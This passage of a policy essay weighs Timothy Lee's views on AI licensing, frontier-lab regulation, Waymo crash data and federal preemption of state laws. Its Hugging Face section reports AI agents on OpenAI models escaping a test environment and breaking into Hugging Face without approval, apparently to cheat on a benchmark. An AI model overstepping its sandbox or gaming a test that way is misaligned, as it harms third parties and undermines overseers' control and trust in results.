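There is some evidence that governments and labs are unprepared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises the think tank ran in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI lab. It concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. The results of a role-playing exercise depend on the scenario its designers choose, so the evidence is suggestive at best. But a government can improve its monitoring without stopping anyone from building or releasing a model, and most of Lee's objections to licensing don't apply to better monitoring.

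Officials may also intervene without a law. In 2026 the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June the government restricted another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, days after its public release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball explained that in the few months before rivals catch up, labs recover much of what they spend on training, so every week of delay hurts them.

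Lee warned in 2023 about vague licensing, and a form of it later arrived without Congress passing a licensing law. A statute might not have stopped the White House from going further, but it could have given companies a published threshold and a law to cite in court. The episode weakens the case for "no AI policy", since the absence of a law may let whoever is in the White House set the policy.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

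In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of those models, including one it had not yet released. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark* says OpenAI had not explicitly told its models to do this. A benchmark is a standard test used to compare models.

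The models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers, so they did not escape in the sense Altman had described to the Senate. Alan Woodward, one of the experts Scientific American consulted, rejected the idea that the agents had run amok. Even so, a danger that was mostly hypothetical in 2023 now has a real example with an identifiable victim.

The break-in supports parts of Lee's argument. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder largely with AI-based defences, which is roughly how Lee expected people to deal with a rogue system. The agents' attempt to cheat also supports his doubts about safety tests. But OpenAI's failure to keep the agents inside its own test environment counts against his view that people would find it much easier to keep control of AI than Yudkowsky and Soares feared.

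Marcus's FDA-style review would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because it would have applied just before wide deployment and the accident happened during internal testing. Altman's licence could have covered development too, but it would have helped only if it had required secure test environments. The European Union already had a narrower rule in Article 55 of its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends heavily on one definition, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret it with the law's purpose in mind. That supports Lee's claim that lawmakers struggle to anticipate problems, but fixing a definition in an existing law is easier than starting a reporting system after an accident.

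California sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The same month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that AI companies faced "loss-of-control lawsuits". If California wins, other labs will have a stronger reason to secure their tests, even without a licensing agency. Such liability fits well with a presumption against ex ante rules. It works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay, and a judgment years later wouldn't help the people who died.

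In the subtitle of its article on the break-in, Understanding AI urged organisations to "move quickly to patch vulnerabilities", which is close to Lee's 2023 advice on cybersecurity. This isn't enough to tell whether he has changed his mind about licensing, and his view of the lawsuit is unclear.

### Amodei's plan

Four months after the break-in, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed federal legislation for leading labs. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

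Lee's complaint in 2023 that nobody had worked out the details is harder to make now that Congress also has specific proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model above a computing threshold would have to disclose information and report incidents, whatever its revenue. The top tier, about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continually. Basing duties on a company's size resembles the approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which would regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. Lee's advice to wait has held up fairly well in this respect, since lawmakers in 2026 have better options than Altman gave them.

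Some critics still worry that regulation would protect incumbents. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that August that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* dismissed his call to pace the frontier as unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI.

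Lee's view of the plan is also unclear. He usually asks what harm a rule would prevent and whether it would work, and the answers differ for different parts of the plan. The Hugging Face break-in is a concrete reason to want evaluators inside labs, where they could inspect a test environment before anyone switched the agents on. They could miss things, but this is a much easier task than deciding whether a superintelligent model is sincere.

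The power to block training is closer to Altman's licence. Officials would have to judge the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, and a wrong decision could stop a useful one. The 60-to-90-day wait is simpler to enforce and would not necessarily delay sales, so Ball's point about lost revenue applies less to it. Its value depends on whether AI systems that help build their successors would otherwise improve faster than people can check them. Lee's review gives some reason to doubt that they would, since he expects slow real-world experiments to limit what intelligence can achieve. His reasoning is stronger for biology and war than for software, where an AI can run many of its experiments on a computer.

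## Driverless cars, and whether states or Washington should make the rules

Lee has covered companies' slow, real-world experiments with driverless cars since 2016. In August 2024, while California was still deciding on SB 1047, he published *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, subtitled "A productive safety debate needs to get specific." The article opens with a survey that the New York Times reporter John Markoff described in 2016. One question was whether a driverless car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, since the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider.

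Such dilemmas have little to do with the accidents that driverless cars have. Lee's colleague Kai Williams reviewed 78 crashes that Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google, reported between August 2025 and March 2026. Each crash injured someone or set off an airbag. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes none that involved a choice about whom to hit. In the closest case, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle then hit the Waymo from behind.

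### What the crash figures show

In *Self-Driving Cars*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from about mid-2024, Lee explained why safety is hard to prove even with real data. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had covered about 20 million driverless miles without a death, which proved almost nothing, because ordinary drivers would probably have gone that far without one too. He thought proof would take 200 to 400 million miles. The arithmetic supports his estimate, since a fleet that matched the human rate would average three fatal crashes in 300 million miles and would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of having none.

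Injuries are common enough that Waymo's record can already be compared with that of human drivers. As Lee remembered it, Waymo had one injury crash every 2.4 million miles, compared with one every 350,000 miles for people driving on comparable roads. He trusted Waymo's crash count because its cars carry so many sensors. He was less sure of the human figure because people don't file police reports for minor crashes like clipping a shopping cart, but leaving those crashes out makes human drivers look safer than they are. He was also reassured that Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, had compared Waymo's record with its own claims data and put its name on the result.

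Lee later reviewed 38 serious Waymo crashes himself. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo robotaxis drive better than humans* (2025), he found one that was unquestionably Waymo's fault, an odd case involving a plastic crate and a scooter, and three where he couldn't be certain. Williams found a similar pattern in his 78:

- In 48 crashes another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half of them while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.
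- In 24, somebody hit the Waymo from another direction.
- In two, nothing touched the Waymo.
- In four, the fault was mixed or unclear. In one of these a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour.

Reviews like these depend heavily on Waymo's own accounts, and blame is hard to measure because a tally of who hit whom can miss a car's part in a crash. In one of the two crashes where nothing touched the Waymo, it had been stopped for more than two minutes in a lane of a San Francisco freeway, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

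Comparing crash rates avoids some of this because it doesn't require assigning blame. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that Waymo had 34 crashes that set off an airbag over 96 million miles, while the company estimated that human drivers would have had 159. Waymo's figures through the end of 2025 show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities.

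The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published an independent check in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 68 percent across four cities for crashes that a person would typically report to the police. That category is broader than injury crashes, which may explain the lower figure. Some transport researchers remain unconvinced, and the evidence on deaths is still the weakest. Waymo's total reached 170 million miles in December 2025 and was growing by almost 15 million a month. At that pace it would have passed 300 million in the autumn of 2026, in the middle of Lee's range. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether to count deaths like that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025 and landed in the path of another car.

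### Who regulates a car with no driver

The federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for how cars must be built, and carmakers test their own models and certify that they comply. These are ex ante rules, but carmakers don't have to wait for a permit. Waymo buys cars that already meet the standards and adds sensors and computers, so the federal rules have barely delayed it.

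States used to deal only with human drivers, and they have responded very differently to driverless cars. California requires a company to get permits along the way and to test with a safety driver, who can take over the wheel, before it may run empty cars or carry paying customers. Lee told The Cognitive Revolution that in Texas "pretty much anybody can do anything".

Liability applies in every state, and Lee used it to distinguish driver assistance from driverless cars. He said Tesla would blame the person in the driver's seat if one of its cars crashed with the assistance system on, whereas Waymo is responsible for its own cars. He thought companies in states with looser rules worried more about lawsuits than about regulators.

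Lee once expected regulation to be a much bigger obstacle to driverless cars. In 2010 the writer Ryan Avent bet him that Avent's newborn daughter would never need a driving licence, and Lee won $500. He was right for the wrong reasons, according to the episode notes of *AI Summer*, a podcast he has hosted with Dean Ball. Logistics and a long list of rare situations, such as fires and crash scenes, had slowed the technology more than regulation had.

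In the 2024 interview he even said he would "absolutely like to have more regulation" of one kind, a requirement that companies report mileage. NHTSA had begun to require crash reports nationwide, but companies did not have to say how many miles they had driven, so nobody could work out a proper crash rate for Tesla. Lee presumes against new rules, but he readily supported this one because he could name both the problem and the remedy. There is still no national requirement to report mileage, and IIHS also concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

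After Senator Ed Markey questioned Waymo about its remote operators in the Philippines, Lee also said on *AI Summer* in February 2026 that there were legitimate reasons to prefer operators based in the United States for safety-critical roles. He did not go as far as asking for a law.

California's oversight was useful at least once. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Regulators said Cruise had shown them video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise denied this, but Lee was inclined to believe the regulators. California asked the company to stop operating, and it did. A lawsuit might have compensated the woman, but it would have taken much longer to get the cars off the road. Public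 pressure probably also mattered, since Cruise suspended its service in Austin and Phoenix too, where Lee believed nobody had ordered it to.

### Boston's proposed ban and the federal bills

Lee is much more hostile to bans. In *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, Lee (2025) described a four-hour hearing at which Boston city councillors attacked Waymo, largely over drivers' jobs. The next day one of them announced legislation to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, which would defeat the purpose of a driverless taxi. Lee contrasted this with California's rules, which are stricter than those in Texas but haven't kept Waymo out. He argued that no compromise on safety would satisfy the Teamsters, the union behind many of these proposals, because the union wanted to keep the cars off the road. Given Waymo's record, he thought bans were likely to cause more deaths than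 they prevented.

The crash figures support Lee on safety, but they don't address a councillor's worries about taxi drivers' incomes. Lee pointed to cheaper deliveries and the time commuters would save, but did not say what should happen to the drivers. The councillors later addressed jobs in a proposed ordinance, described in Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). It would keep driverless cars out of Boston until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers, and would require a human operator after that. Some passengers would be worse off under these rules. GBH's *What will it take for driverless taxis to come to Boston* (2026) reports that disabled riders, who complain of discrimination by Uber and Lyft drivers, are excited about a car that would have to pick them up.

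The outcome depends a lot on which level of government decides. San Francisco's supervisors opposed Waymo too, but state law gave them so little power over its taxis that they directed their frustration at a 44-space employee car park instead. Governor Newsom twice vetoed bills to require human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks. When the newsletter Changing Lanes reposted Lee's article, its writer added that cities must not regulate the technology at all, which he thought Lee had only hinted at.

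Congress has been trying to limit state rules since 2017, when the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act. The problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017), was that NHTSA would need many years to write standards, which might be obsolete by then, and nearly half the states had already passed their own laws. The Senate's version never reached the floor, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, blames bad-faith arguments by safety advocates. But Robohub's *The senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority* (2017) raised a serious objection to the Senate bill. States also enforce traffic laws, regulate car insurance and let victims recover money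 from whoever injured them, and the article warned that the bill could override many of these functions.

A new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its vehicle is safe, and would then bar states from banning the vehicle, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

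In the 2024 interview, about a year before the Boston hearing, Lee said that Congress could make every locality accept driverless cars, but that he didn't think state and local rules were "a huge factor". By 2025 he feared that bans would spread across Democratic-led cities and states. If they did, preemption would matter much more than he had thought.

### How far the comparison carries

The specific debate Lee wants is unusually easy to have about cars. Crashes are easy to identify, companies can count miles, and human drivers provide a standard to beat. General-purpose AI has no such obvious measures. If a chatbot helps somebody write malware, the damage may appear months later on a hospital's computers, with no report linking it to the chatbot. It is also unclear what would replace miles driven, since counting a million requests for recipes does little to measure the risk from one request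 for an exploit.

Rare disasters are even harder to assess. Lee warned that even Waymo's good record on minor crashes might not predict deaths, because a random bug could kill a person every 50 million miles without causing minor crashes. People can learn how often driverless cars kill by driving more miles and counting the deaths, but few would accept that approach to an AI-assisted attack that could kill thousands. Waymo could also start in Phoenix and add one city at a time, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights releases it everywhere at once.

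The comparison works better for AI products with a single job. A hospital could compare how many tumours an AI system misses with how many its radiologists miss. The European Union applies a product-safety approach much more widely. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, builds on its product-safety rules and sorts AI systems into tiers by risk, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. Lee does not appear to have set out a view of the Act in writing, though he and Ball discussed European AI regulation in AI Summer's *Dean and Tim on Deep Research and the Paris Summit* (2025).

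### The fight over state AI laws

American states have passed AI laws, and opponents in Washington have tried several ways to override them. In 2025 supporters of preemption added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. According to LawAI, they later cut the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. But in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) and provided for a task force to challenge state laws in court. According to a LawAI commentary, the best-known state laws on frontier AI will probably survive a claim that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce.

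Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which could affect laws such as SB 53, and would set federal rules, including measures against catastrophic risks. Industry, civil society and labour groups all raised objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Even sympathetic readers disagree about how much state law it would override. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* calls its preemption "extremely narrow" and disagrees with Charlie Bullock, an analyst who defended much of the draft but called the same provision "sweeping". Congress does not appear to have voted on it, and any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets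 in January 2027 will have to start again.

The main argument for preemption is that one state can end up regulating the whole country. An article in Lawfare gives SB 1047 as an example, because so many leading models come from California. On the other side, *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, concedes that companies find uniform laws easier to follow and that state lawmakers have fewer resources than Congress. It objects to blocking state rules without replacing them with federal ones. That was a strong argument against the 2025 moratorium, but it is weaker against a draft that includes federal rules. Lee does not appear to have taken a written position on federal preemption of state AI laws.

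Driverless cars suggest one way to judge the dispute, which is to ask whether people can compare the results of different state rules. They can with robotaxis, because California requires permits and Texas requires very little. They can't with rules on training AI models, because a developer usually builds one model for all fifty states, so the strictest state's rule can govern the version everybody gets. The case for a single national rule is therefore stronger for model development than for robotaxis, provided that Congress writes one.
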